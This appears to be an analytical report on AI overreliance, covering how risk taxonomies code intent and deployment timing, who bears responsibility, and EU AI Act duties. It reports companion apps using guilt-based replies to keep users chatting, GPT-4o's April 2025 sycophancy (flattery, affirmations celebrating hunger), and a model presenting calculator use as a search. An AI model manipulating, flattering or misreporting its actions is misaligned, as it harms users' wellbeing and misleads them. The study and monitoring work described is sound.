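The best evidence of design that discourages people from leaving comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp. They examined how six popular companion apps replied to 1,200 farewells. In more than a third of cases, the app used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or describing the companion physically holding them back. One of the six apps, which focused on well-being, used no such tactics, so companion apps can work without them.

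The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The manipulative replies increased people's activity in the app after they said goodbye by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell. People seem to have stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This is good evidence that the replies delay people, but showing that they create dependence would require following users for weeks or months. Someone who stays to complain may delete the app the next day, and in a further experiment some of the tactics made people more inclined to stop using it.

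Outsiders also cannot be sure from the replies alone that a developer sought this effect. The developer may have written the replies, or rewarded the model for long conversations without asking how it achieved them. Or the model may have picked up clingy goodbyes from romantic fiction. Internal test results would help distinguish these explanations. But a developer that learns of the finding and leaves the replies unchanged has at least accepted the effect, whatever it intended at first. A code for intent can therefore become outdated even if the product stays the same.

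### Expected and desired outcomes

The word "intentional" can mean that someone expected an outcome or that they wanted it. Of the four ways dependence can arise, the choice of meaning changes the classification of only one, in which the developer foresees the dependence and accepts it without wanting it.

| What the developer knew and wanted | If intentional means expected | If intentional means desired |
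|---|---|---|
| Nobody expected dependence | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| The developer should have foreseen it but didn't | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| The developer foresaw it and accepted it as a side effect | Intentional | Unintentional |
| The developer wanted it | Intentional | Intentional |

Jeremy Bentham called an outcome "obliquely" intentional if a person foresees it as a consequence of an act but doesn't aim at it. The published definition in the Causal Taxonomy uses the phrase "expected outcome", so it seems to count such outcomes as intentional.

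An early draft, recorded in Slattery and colleagues' supplementary notes, defined unintentional risks differently, as those due to "unintended consequences, mistakes, or side effects". Under that definition, a side effect that a company had foreseen would have counted as unintentional. Two coders thought the draft definitions of intent were underspecified, so the team replaced them with ones it considered more detailed and less circular. The change moved foreseen side effects into the intentional category, perhaps inadvertently.

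A coder who reads the notes that accompany the final version could reasonably take "intentional" to mean either expected or wanted. The notes describe intentional risks as expected outcomes, but their examples are of an AI system that someone programs to deceive people or to be biased, which are outcomes the programmer wants. They describe unintentional risks as "unintended consequences", which can include consequences that someone foresaw.

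Each meaning of "intentional" has awkward results. Suppose a hospital buys prescribing software that prevents more errors than it causes, knowing that its doctors will sometimes miss an error because the software didn't flag it. If intentional means expected, the hospital intentionally causes those missed errors and gets the same code as someone who tampers with the software to poison patients. If intentional means desired, a company that knows its app will make thousands of people dependent, but doesn't want that, gets the same code as a company that didn't know.

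It is also unclear when an outcome counts as expected. Suppose a company has a million users and knows that one in a thousand will become dependent. It can expect about 1,000 dependent users, but it should expect any particular user not to become dependent. A coder may therefore classify one man's dependence as unexpected after reading a report about him, but as expected after reading the company's forecasts.

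The same ambiguity affects the user's intentions. A lawyer who files a brief without checking its citations doesn't want any of them to be false. But if she uses a tool for hundreds of citations and knows that it invents one in 50, she should expect some to be false. Her overreliance is unintentional if intent means wanting the result, but arguably intentional if expecting it is enough.

Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by not making a ban depend entirely on a company's intent. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) bans certain manipulative techniques if their "objective" or their "effect" is to materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A company can't escape the ban merely by showing that it didn't intend the harm. Intent still matters, because the techniques must be subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive.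 If a model learned by accident to respond to goodbyes by pressing users to stay, its developer could argue that the manipulation wasn't purposeful.

### Two senses of misuse

Much of the confusion about intent comes from the word "misuse", which means overreliance in Parasuraman and Riley's work but deliberate harm in much recent writing about AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, for example, describes its fourth domain as "intentional misuse of AI systems by bad actors". Someone who asks for figures on "misuse" could therefore receive counts of either overreliance or deliberate harm.

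The EU's AI Act uses "misuse" more broadly than either. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that isn't in accordance with a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The person doesn't need to mean any harm. Asking a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain, although its instructions say not to use it in emergencies, would be an example. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the developers of those systems will have to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use.

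The concept of foreseeable misuse is useful for thinking about overreliance because it depends on what the developer could have predicted rather than what the user wanted. It distinguishes a developer that missed an obvious danger from one that couldn't reasonably have predicted it, which the Causal Taxonomy's two main intent codes don't do.

But much overreliance isn't misuse in the EU's sense. A doctor who follows a wrong alert from prescribing software is using it for the purpose its developer intended. Under the Act, the intended purpose includes what the developer says in its instructions and advertising. If a company advertises an app as a friend who is always there, a user who turns to it every night is using it as intended. Any dependence that follows is a risk of normal use, and the company can't attribute it to customer misuse.

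### Is overreliance an accident?

People who organise AI risks often separate accidents from malicious misuse. An argument for putting overreliance with the accidents might go like this:

1. Users don't set out to rely on AI too much, so overreliance is unintentional.
2. If a harm is unintentional, it is an accident.
3. Accidents and malicious misuse are different kinds of risk, and no case belongs to both.

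By this argument, overreliance is an accident and has nothing to do with malicious misuse. The argument is attractive because each step is roughly true of the standard examples. The lawyers who cited invented cases in court did not mean to, their false brief looks like an accident, and they have little in common with criminals who use AI to write phishing emails.

The claim that overreliance is unintentional is the best supported of the three, as long as it is limited to users. Ibrahim and colleagues found that definitions from several disciplines agree on it, and the repository's codes fit it fairly well. It does not hold for everyone involved, because a developer can seek dependence or knowingly accept it. It is also doubtful for users who deliberately skip a check to save time, since they don't want to make a mistake but have decided that the time saved is worth an occasional one.

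Calling overreliance accidental is harder to justify than calling it unintentional. People usually call something an accident when it was hard to predict or when something went wrong. Researchers have predicted overreliance for decades, and it occurs when a system works as its developer promised. If a developer says that its tool is right 95% of the time and a user accepts every answer, the user will predictably accept some wrong ones.

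Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give a more general reason to doubt this step. They argue that people who think only about accidents and misuse tend to look for the person or system that went wrong at the end of a chain of events. They add a structural perspective, which examines how a technology changes people's incentives and circumstances, and how these in turn affect the way people build and use it. Harm can arise this way even when nobody acts maliciously and no machine malfunctions.

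A law firm might file a brief with false citations after a series of understandable decisions, even though nobody wanted that result. AI tools make drafting quicker, so rival firms lower their fees. The firm has to match them, and its partners give each lawyer more cases. The lawyers then have less time to check each brief, while more of the text comes from a system that sometimes invents things. If the firm calls the result an accident and disciplines one lawyer, the caseloads and deadlines that led to it will stay the same.

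Skill loss fits this account even better. A hospital may need AI to get through its waiting list, and each doctor may have good reasons to use it, but the doctors may still get less of the practice they need to notice its mistakes. It would be strange to call this an accident, since nothing unusual happens on any particular day.

A structural explanation can also be too convenient, because almost any mistake has some pressure behind it. A lawyer with a heavy workload could still have looked up six cases. For a single case, the explanation may be only plausible. It is most helpful when the same failure keeps happening to different people in similar conditions.

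The Causal Taxonomy once had a category that might have covered some of these cases. The team based the taxonomy on Yampolskiy's, which includes dangers that come from the "environment". In the first draft, "environmental" was a type of intent for risks that occur "without an intentional actor". The coders found that they could code all such risks as unintentional, and the team moved "environmental" to the list of actors. The team later reduced each category to two main codes and "other". This made the taxonomy easier to apply, but readers can no longer distinguish risks that come from people's surroundings from risks whose cause is unclear.

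Fraud is a clear counterexample to the claim that no case can be both an accident and malicious misuse. When a fraudster poses as a trusted AI companion, the user's overreliance is unintentional, the fraudster's deception is intentional, and the loss requires both. Weidinger and colleagues already worried in their taxonomy that human-like systems would give people new ways to exploit users' trust. According to PromptRiskDB, the entries in 5.1 of the 2022 version together include all three codes for intent.

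A defender could reply that this is two risks, overreliance and fraud, and that a coder can record each separately. This works in a database that allows several codes per event. The repository allows only one per risk, so a coder has to decide whether the man with the gift cards is mainly a victim of fraud or someone who trusted an app too much. Classifying the case as fraud is probably more useful to the police. But if every coder does this, a company that looks up overreliance will underestimate how much criminals can gain from its users' trust.

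Most overreliance can occur without anyone acting maliciously, and many defences against malicious people, such as blocking criminals' accounts, don't help a doctor who follows a wrong alert. It is therefore reasonable to plan defences against overreliance and malicious use separately, as long as nobody concludes that overreliance is unforeseeable or that companies never seek it.

### The case for a simple label

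Despite these problems, there is a good case for recording intent with a single, simple code. The most practical reason is that people who intend harm adapt. If a bank blocks one kind of scam, scammers try another, so the bank has to keep watching them. When a hospital improves an alert to help tired doctors catch errors, the doctors don't try to get around it. A simple code lets an organisation quickly separate the risks that involve an opponent from those that don't, which helps it decide how to test its defences.

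The intent code is still worth keeping, even though overreliance is harder to classify, because it is informative about most of the other subdomains. Slattery and colleagues classified 89% of the risks under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale as intentional, and 88% of those under unequal performance across groups as unintentional. Someone who wants a list of deliberate attacks can get a good one by filtering the database by intent.

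More detailed codes would have drawbacks too. The team's first draft had five codes for intent, and the coders found some of them hard to tell apart. Most of the lists in the repository describe a risk in a sentence or two and don't include what a developer foresaw, so a coder choosing between "foreseeable", "foreseen" and "sought" would often be guessing. A wrong guess could amount to accusing a company of manipulating its customers. Choosing "other", as the coders did for 30% of the risks, is more honest.

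This defence works only if readers don't take "intentional" to mean malicious. The malicious actors and misuse domain accounts for 16% of the repository's risks, so more than half of the intentional risks must come from other domains. These include risks from companies racing to release products and from AI systems pursuing their own goals. Similarly, at least 133 of the 416 intentional incidents in the AI Incident Database fall outside the malicious domain.

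For overreliance, the simple code would be much more useful if it also recorded whose intention it refers to and whether the developer expected the harm. Coders could leave either field blank when the source lacks the information. The lonely man's case would then be coded as unintentional on his part, with a note that the developer had tested which replies kept people talking. This would take a coder perhaps a minute longer, and a regulator could find the case without searching every unintentional risk in the database.

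## What it means for a risk to be post-deployment

The Causal Taxonomy also records timing, which can be hard to code for overreliance because the causes and effects may be years apart. A lonely man can't depend on a companion app before he has it, which suggests that his case is post-deployment. But the developer may have decided to reward long conversations a year before he downloaded the app, and another year may pass before anyone notices that he has stopped seeing his friends.

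### The timing codes and their figures

Slattery and colleagues code a risk as pre-deployment if its source presents it as occurring before the AI is deployed, and as post-deployment if it occurs after the model has been trained and deployed. "Other" covers risks that span both phases and risks with no clear timing. Yampolskiy's taxonomy, their starting point, doesn't define deployment. They took it to mean that end users, not just developers, are using the product.

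By these definitions, 62% of the coded risks are post-deployment, 13% are pre-deployment and 25% are classed as other. Slattery and colleagues worry that too much attention to deployed systems could hide dangers that arise during development. They add that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are.

The imbalance is even greater among real incidents. The AI Incident Database lists 958 of its 988 coded incidents (97%) as post-deployment, 22 as pre-deployment and 8 as other. A high post-deployment share was almost inevitable, because an event usually enters the database only if a system has harmed someone and somebody has noticed and reported it. A system that only its developers use can harm few people, and those developers have little reason to publicize the harm. A flaw that dates from training will normally appear in the database only after it has hurt a member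 of the public, so the figure could be 97% even if every one of these harms began with a mistake made before release.

### Cause, harm and discovery

The definitions refer to when a risk "occurs", which could mean when someone introduces the cause, when the harm happens or when anyone can know about it. Slattery and colleagues' examples aren't consistent on this. They give vulnerabilities from coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment risk, which classifies the risk by when its cause arises, since a vulnerability usually does no harm until someone attacks a product in use. Classifying overreliance the same way would make many cases pre-deployment, because the developer had already trained the model to sound certain or to flatter people.

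| Case | When someone introduces the cause | When the harm occurs | When someone can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers cite invented court cases | When the developer trains a model that invents cases, and when the lawyers skip the check | When the lawyers file the brief | Before release, by testing the model for invented citations, or later, by looking up the cases |
| A doctor loses skill at finding growths | When the hospital introduces detection software and the doctor practises less without it | Gradually, over months | After months, if someone examines the doctor's work without the software |
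| A man becomes dependent on a companion app | When the developer rewards long conversations, and as he gets into the habit of using it | Gradually, over many evenings | When he loses access to the app, or when his friends ask where he has been |

All three cases are post-deployment if the code refers to when the harm occurs. But the developer could have found the invented citations before it had any customers, whereas no test of the detection software alone would have revealed the doctor's decline.

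### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how far apart these dates can be. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training changes. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably favoured flattery. OpenAI also changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal,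 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the model because of the positive reaction in the A/B test, and later said this was "the wrong call".

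The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and users quickly noticed the change. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes uncritical praise for almost any idea, however impractical or harmful. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a user who begged ChatGPT to stop after it called an ordinary remark deep. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more worrying case, attributed to Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

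By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a post from Tuesday 29 April in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said free users had the old version back and paying users would follow. The episode lasted about five days.

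OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that Tuesday. It attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and failing to consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison (2025), who blogs about software, called the post "relatively thin". OpenAI published the longer account on 2 May.

In this episode, only the harm was post-deployment. OpenAI introduced the cause before releasing the update, and its testers had already seen some sign of trouble. The importance of their concerns is easier to see in hindsight, because testers may well find something slightly off about many updates that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little. A test for sycophancy could have shown whether the concerns were justified, and OpenAI said it would add one. It also promised to let concerns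 about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

The cause was also partly post-deployment, because people already using ChatGPT gave the thumbs-up ratings that helped train the flattery into the next version.

OpenAI could withdraw the update within days because flattery is visible in a single reply. If the update had instead made a few people more dependent on ChatGPT each month, through replies that looked kind and sensible, nobody would have posted screenshots of those replies. The change might even have looked like an improvement in an A/B test, since the measures OpenAI lists for these tests include ratings, preferences and usage patterns, and people who depend on a chatbot presumably use it more.

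### What developers can test before release

Developers can test a model for traits that encourage overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues say these include sycophancy, expressions of certainty and human-like language. A tester can state something false and see whether the model agrees, compare how certain its answers sound with how often they are right, or count how often it claims to have feelings. Such tests are fairly cheap and need no volunteers, but artificial questions are a poor guide to how often a trait will appear in ordinary use.

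OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave after release. Researchers take recent conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. Software then checks the new replies for misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same checks on the new model's real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

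Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method on four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and lying about tool use. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For some kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI also had an older test made up of prompts that had caused trouble before. On those kinds, the new method was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%.

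Predicting the actual rates was harder. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is good enough for many purposes. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. It did beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. In one large error, the method predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2.

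Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the real environment. This suggests that users didn't change what they typed enough to spoil the forecasts, at least between two fairly similar models. A model that remembered everything or spoke in a friend's voice might change people's behaviour much more.

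The method would probably have caught the flattery in April 2025, which was common and visible in single replies, if someone had checked for it. It is less suited to rare behaviour, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The main experiments also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, where much of the reliance on AI at work occurs. Outsiders can't see private conversations, and when OpenAI's researchers instead used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers need ways to test models under realistic conditions. For now, they have to do this with poorer data than the developer has.

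A more basic limit is that the method predicts only the model's output, and overreliance is a person's response to that output. Developers can have another language model play the user, but simulated users differ from people in relevant ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on customer-service tasks carried out with an AI agent. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulated users were too cooperative and rated the agent too highly. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where people would push back. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users.

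*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an average can hide differences between simulated and real users. The researchers chose tasks on which an agent had succeeded 50% of the time overall with simulated users, and it succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans. But on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people, and on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. Part of the last gap is to be expected, because the researchers had tried each task only five times with simulated users, and more attempts might have produced some successes. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, so a developer could overlook a problem that mainly affects one group.

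Neither experiment measured overreliance, and it is hard to guess whether simulated users would lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate it. A simulated user that never argues might accept too many wrong answers, while one with a language model's knowledge might spot mistakes that most people would miss. Simulated users also have no deadlines that could push them to rely on the system, and no friendships that could suffer if they did.

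Short studies with real people are better for this purpose. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments took a single session, and a developer could run something similar on each new model. This would measure fairly well how often people accept a model's errors, but it would be much less informative about rare harms. If one user in a thousand became emotionally dependent on a chatbot, a study of 1,000 people would have more than a one in three chance of including none of them.

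### What takes months to appear

A study that lasts an afternoon can't detect habits or lost skills. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring the results of advice days or weeks later, but even this may be too soon. The Polish colonoscopy study, for example, compared three-month periods. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a three-month study of each version would often have ended after the next version was released.

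Long studies before release are therefore possible, but they don't fit the pace at which companies release models. They might still be worthwhile, because some causes of skill loss change little from one version to the next. If instant answers make students worse at fractions, a careful study of last year's chatbot is probably informative about this year's. Before release, it is also easier to find a comparison group that has never used the product, because hardly anyone has it.

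Changes to institutions are harder still to test in advance. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of medical departments that reorganise their work around AI and reduce human oversight. A hospital can try the software on one ward for six months, but it will probably keep its old staff and procedures in case the trial fails. The danger comes once the hospital trusts the software enough to let those staff go, because there may then be nobody left who can do the work without it.

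### Cases on the boundary

Suppose an engineer at an AI company uses an unreleased model to write code and accepts a flaw that she could have caught. Under the repository's definition this is pre-deployment, because only the developer's own staff are using the model. But she has overrelied on it just as a customer might. If the flawed code ends up in a product, it can also harm people who never use the model. If an accountant at the same company uses the model for spreadsheets, it isn't clear whether he counts as a developer or an end user.

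OpenAI calls such use "internal deployment" and has tried to predict its risks. Its researchers simulated how coding agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, using 120,000 sessions in which employees had worked with GPT-5.4 agents. The newer model misbehaved more in most categories. By the MIT definition, all of this happened before deployment, even though the purpose was to protect people who were about to rely on the system.

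A staged release has no single deployment date. OpenAI counts small A/B tests as pre-deployment checks, but the participants are ordinary ChatGPT users. If one of them had followed the flattering model's advice and quit a job, the harm would have been pre-deployment under OpenAI's classification but post-deployment under MIT's definition. The same ambiguity would apply to the "alpha" phase that OpenAI planned afterwards, in which volunteers try a model early. It makes most sense to treat a system as deployed to each group when that group starts using it.

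Updates make the boundary even less clear. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year when OpenAI changed its training. The change came after the deployment of GPT-4o but before the deployment of the April version, so its classification depends on which of them "the AI" means. The new system prompt on Sunday night then changed the model's behaviour again without retraining. Such changes were not unusual. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to system prompts, among other things, make that comparison uncertain, but they also show how much a product can change between releases.

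Slattery and colleagues concede that their timing categories are a simplification, because developers deploy, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles. Their coders can use "other" for a risk that spans the phases before and after deployment, but they also use it when the source doesn't specify a time, so a reader can't tell which applies.

The axis is still useful for the repository as a whole. A company examining the dangers of its own research can filter for the 13% of risks that are pre-deployment and get a manageable list. The code is much less informative for overreliance, because only a developer's own staff can overrely on a system before its release. The code could also cause some harm if developers took "post-deployment" to mean that they should wait for complaints before looking for the problem.

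A more useful record would give the system's version, the date the cause was introduced, if known, and the earliest test that could have revealed the problem. GPT-4o's flattery and a doctor's lost skill both currently count as post-deployment. With those details, a reader could see that a few days of the right tests might have caught the flattery, while the hospital would have had to keep checking the doctor's skill for months.

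## Who is responsible once a system is in use

Philosophers usually hold people responsible for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, that it might happen and had some control over it. Both conditions go back to Aristotle. Before release, only the developer can meet them. After release, deployers and users learn things the developer doesn't know and make decisions it can't make for them, so several parties may each meet the conditions in part.

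Calling people "responsible" can also mean that they are to blame for acting badly, that they are liable and must pay, or that they have a duty, such as a lawyer's duty to check a brief before anything has gone wrong with it. The law sometimes holds people liable without blaming anyone.

### How knowledge and control move

A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps a lot of control after release. It can quickly change the model for every user. For example, only OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. The developer can also compare millions of conversations, whereas each user sees only their own. A developer that lets people download a model gives up most of this control, because it can't recall their copies or see what they do with them.

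A hospital that buys detection software knows how many examinations each doctor does in a shift, and it decides whether doctors still practise without the software. This puts it in the best position to notice if their detection rate slowly falls, even though it knows little about how the developer trained the software.

The user knows the most about the immediate situation. A lawyer who asks an AI system for citations knows that the brief goes to court tomorrow and that nobody has looked up the cases, while the developer sees at most the request. The lawyer also decides whether to file the brief.

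Overreliance can weaken the user's knowledge and control. A doctor who has lost skill is less able to recognise the software's mistakes, and a person who depends on a companion app may find it hard to stop using it. Judging only the user's last decision is unfair in such cases, since the hospital or the developer may have had better chances to act months earlier.

### The argument from a warning

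One argument for blaming the user rather than the company is that the user freely chose to rely on the chatbot after seeing a notice that it can make mistakes. On this view, people who knowingly and freely take a risk are to blame for what follows.

OpenAI made a related argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. In its November 2025 response, OpenAI denied causing his death, attributed it at least in part to his misuse of the product, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's claims and the parents' allegations that the chatbot had encouraged him are not court findings.

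The argument is convincing in some cases. An adult who invests her own savings on the basis of a chatbot's share tip, after reading the warning and having a week to check the tip, has little reason to complain about the company that provides the chatbot.

A general warning often leaves users knowing too little. The same notice appears under a recipe and under advice about chest pain, and it doesn't help the user tell which answer is wrong. It also leaves out the risk that the user will become dependent or lose a skill. A company can undercut its own warning in its advertising.

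People may also have little choice about whether to rely on a system. Doctors rarely choose their hospital's software, and an employer can set a quota that staff can meet only by accepting most of the system's suggestions. A teenager, or someone in a crisis, is less able to weigh a warning than the woman with the savings.

Even when people make an informed, free choice, they can accept risks only for themselves. A lawyer who skips a check risks her client's case, and the client never saw the notice. The lawyer's knowledge of the risk makes her conduct worse, and it doesn't mean that the client consented.

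The last step, from the user's fault to the company's innocence, is the weakest because two parties can both be at fault for the same harm. Suppose a developer knows that its legal tool invents one citation in 50 and could easily flag any case that doesn't appear in a database. A developer that leaves out the flag has done something wrong, however careless the lawyer using the tool was. Her carelessness may reduce what the developer owes, and courts often divide damages this way.

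### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame an accident on an operator who had limited control over the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system and the people behind it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they misjudged the level. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. The official inquiry recognised systemic problems,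 yet concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

The operators' mistake was closer to underreliance, since they overrode a working safety system. An operator can therefore get the blame either for following a machine or for overruling it, which matters when a law requires a person to oversee the machine.

The law can also hold people responsible for a system they aren't controlling at the time. According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), American regulations make pilots legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it.

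Elish opens with a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The outcome fits Elish's account fairly well, but not perfectly. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone and also criticised Uber's safety culture. How much blame she deserved depends partly on how long anyone can stay attentive to the road while a car drives itself.

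Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made serious mistakes. Her concept is useful as a reason to look for other people who had control, but it can't show that an operator had none. Someone still has to find out what the operator could see and do at the time.

### Whether anyone is responsible

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that the manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for it because they can predict what it will do. A machine that learns may behave in ways that, in principle, neither of them can predict, so he concludes that they can't be morally responsible or liable for such behaviour. Society would have to either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* connects his argument to the idea that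 the less people can directly control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

The argument has less force for overreliance than for some other harms, because a developer can predict how often a problem will occur without predicting each instance. It can measure how many citations in a thousand its model invents, even if it can't tell which ones will be invented, and it can run experiments to see how often people accept the invented ones. A developer that sees those figures and still releases the model does so with both knowledge and control.

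Matthias's worry is more plausible when a harm is new. Weizenbaum could fairly say that he hadn't expected people to become attached to ELIZA. But such a gap closes as people learn about the harm, and victims can still be compensated, since lawmakers can require a manufacturer to pay for a defect it couldn't have predicted.

Elish and Matthias may be describing different stages of the same situation. If a complicated system fails and nobody seems clearly responsible, people who want a culprit may blame whoever was closest to the failure.

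### What professionals sign

There is a good case for holding professionals responsible for whatever they sign, even when a machine wrote it. Clients hire a lawyer because they can't judge a legal argument themselves. The lawyer has the training and the database to check it, and is paid to do so. A strict rule also makes clear in advance who must check the work. Without one, the lawyer could blame the software, its developer could point to the warning, and the client would have no one to hold responsible.

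Elish's objection has little force in the case of the six invented citations, because the lawyers had complete control over whether to look them up. It is more serious when checking would mean redoing the whole job. Suppose a hospital asks a doctor to confirm 200 software readings in a morning. She signs them all but has time to examine only a few, so her signature mostly determines who gets the blame. She should still object to the workload or refuse to sign, if she can do so without losing her job. But the manager who set the number is at least as responsible for the readings nobody examined.

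### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to developers and deployers before anything goes wrong. Most duties relevant to overreliance apply only to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and medicine but usually not ordinary chatbots or companion apps. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

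The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed many of these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Main requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Developers and deployers | Support the AI literacy of staff | Since 2 February 2025; weaker version since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Developers | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
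| Article 26 | Deployers | Assign competent overseers and monitor the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 72 | Developers | Monitor high-risk systems after sale | Not covered by the Omnibus's postponement |

The December 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices.

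According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must support human oversight by building safeguards into the system, identifying measures for the deployer to take, or both. The developer must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Oversight must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse.

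According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that even correct use may pose a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the authorities. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. These logs could show how quickly people accepted each output, if the system records that.

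Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The duty to make people aware of the bias falls on the developer, but the bias appears in the deployer's workplace, where tiredness, workload and training all contribute to it. They see a considerable risk that developers will simply add a notice telling overseers that automation bias exists, and they want Article 14 to require measures that make the bias less likely. Their reading is sensible, but courts and regulators have not yet decided whether it is right.

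Article 26 fills some of this gap, since a doctor with 200 readings to confirm arguably lacks the "necessary support" it requires. But it also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, which a hospital could cite to defend its shifts. A breach may also be hard to prove, because one wrong decision doesn't show that an overseer was biased, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer.

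Laux and Ruschemeier add that a developer worried about compliance might encourage overseers to reject too many of the system's outputs. The Act doesn't mention underreliance, so the developer may face no penalty under Article 14 if doctors ignore good advice, even though patients would suffer.

Under Article 72, the developer must collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's Recital 155, this should let developers learn from experience and correct problems in time. This monitoring could catch a rise in wrong alerts, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that doctors have become worse at working without the software. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament had warned that people who rely on AI may miss chances to refine their skills, but the final recitals omit this warning.

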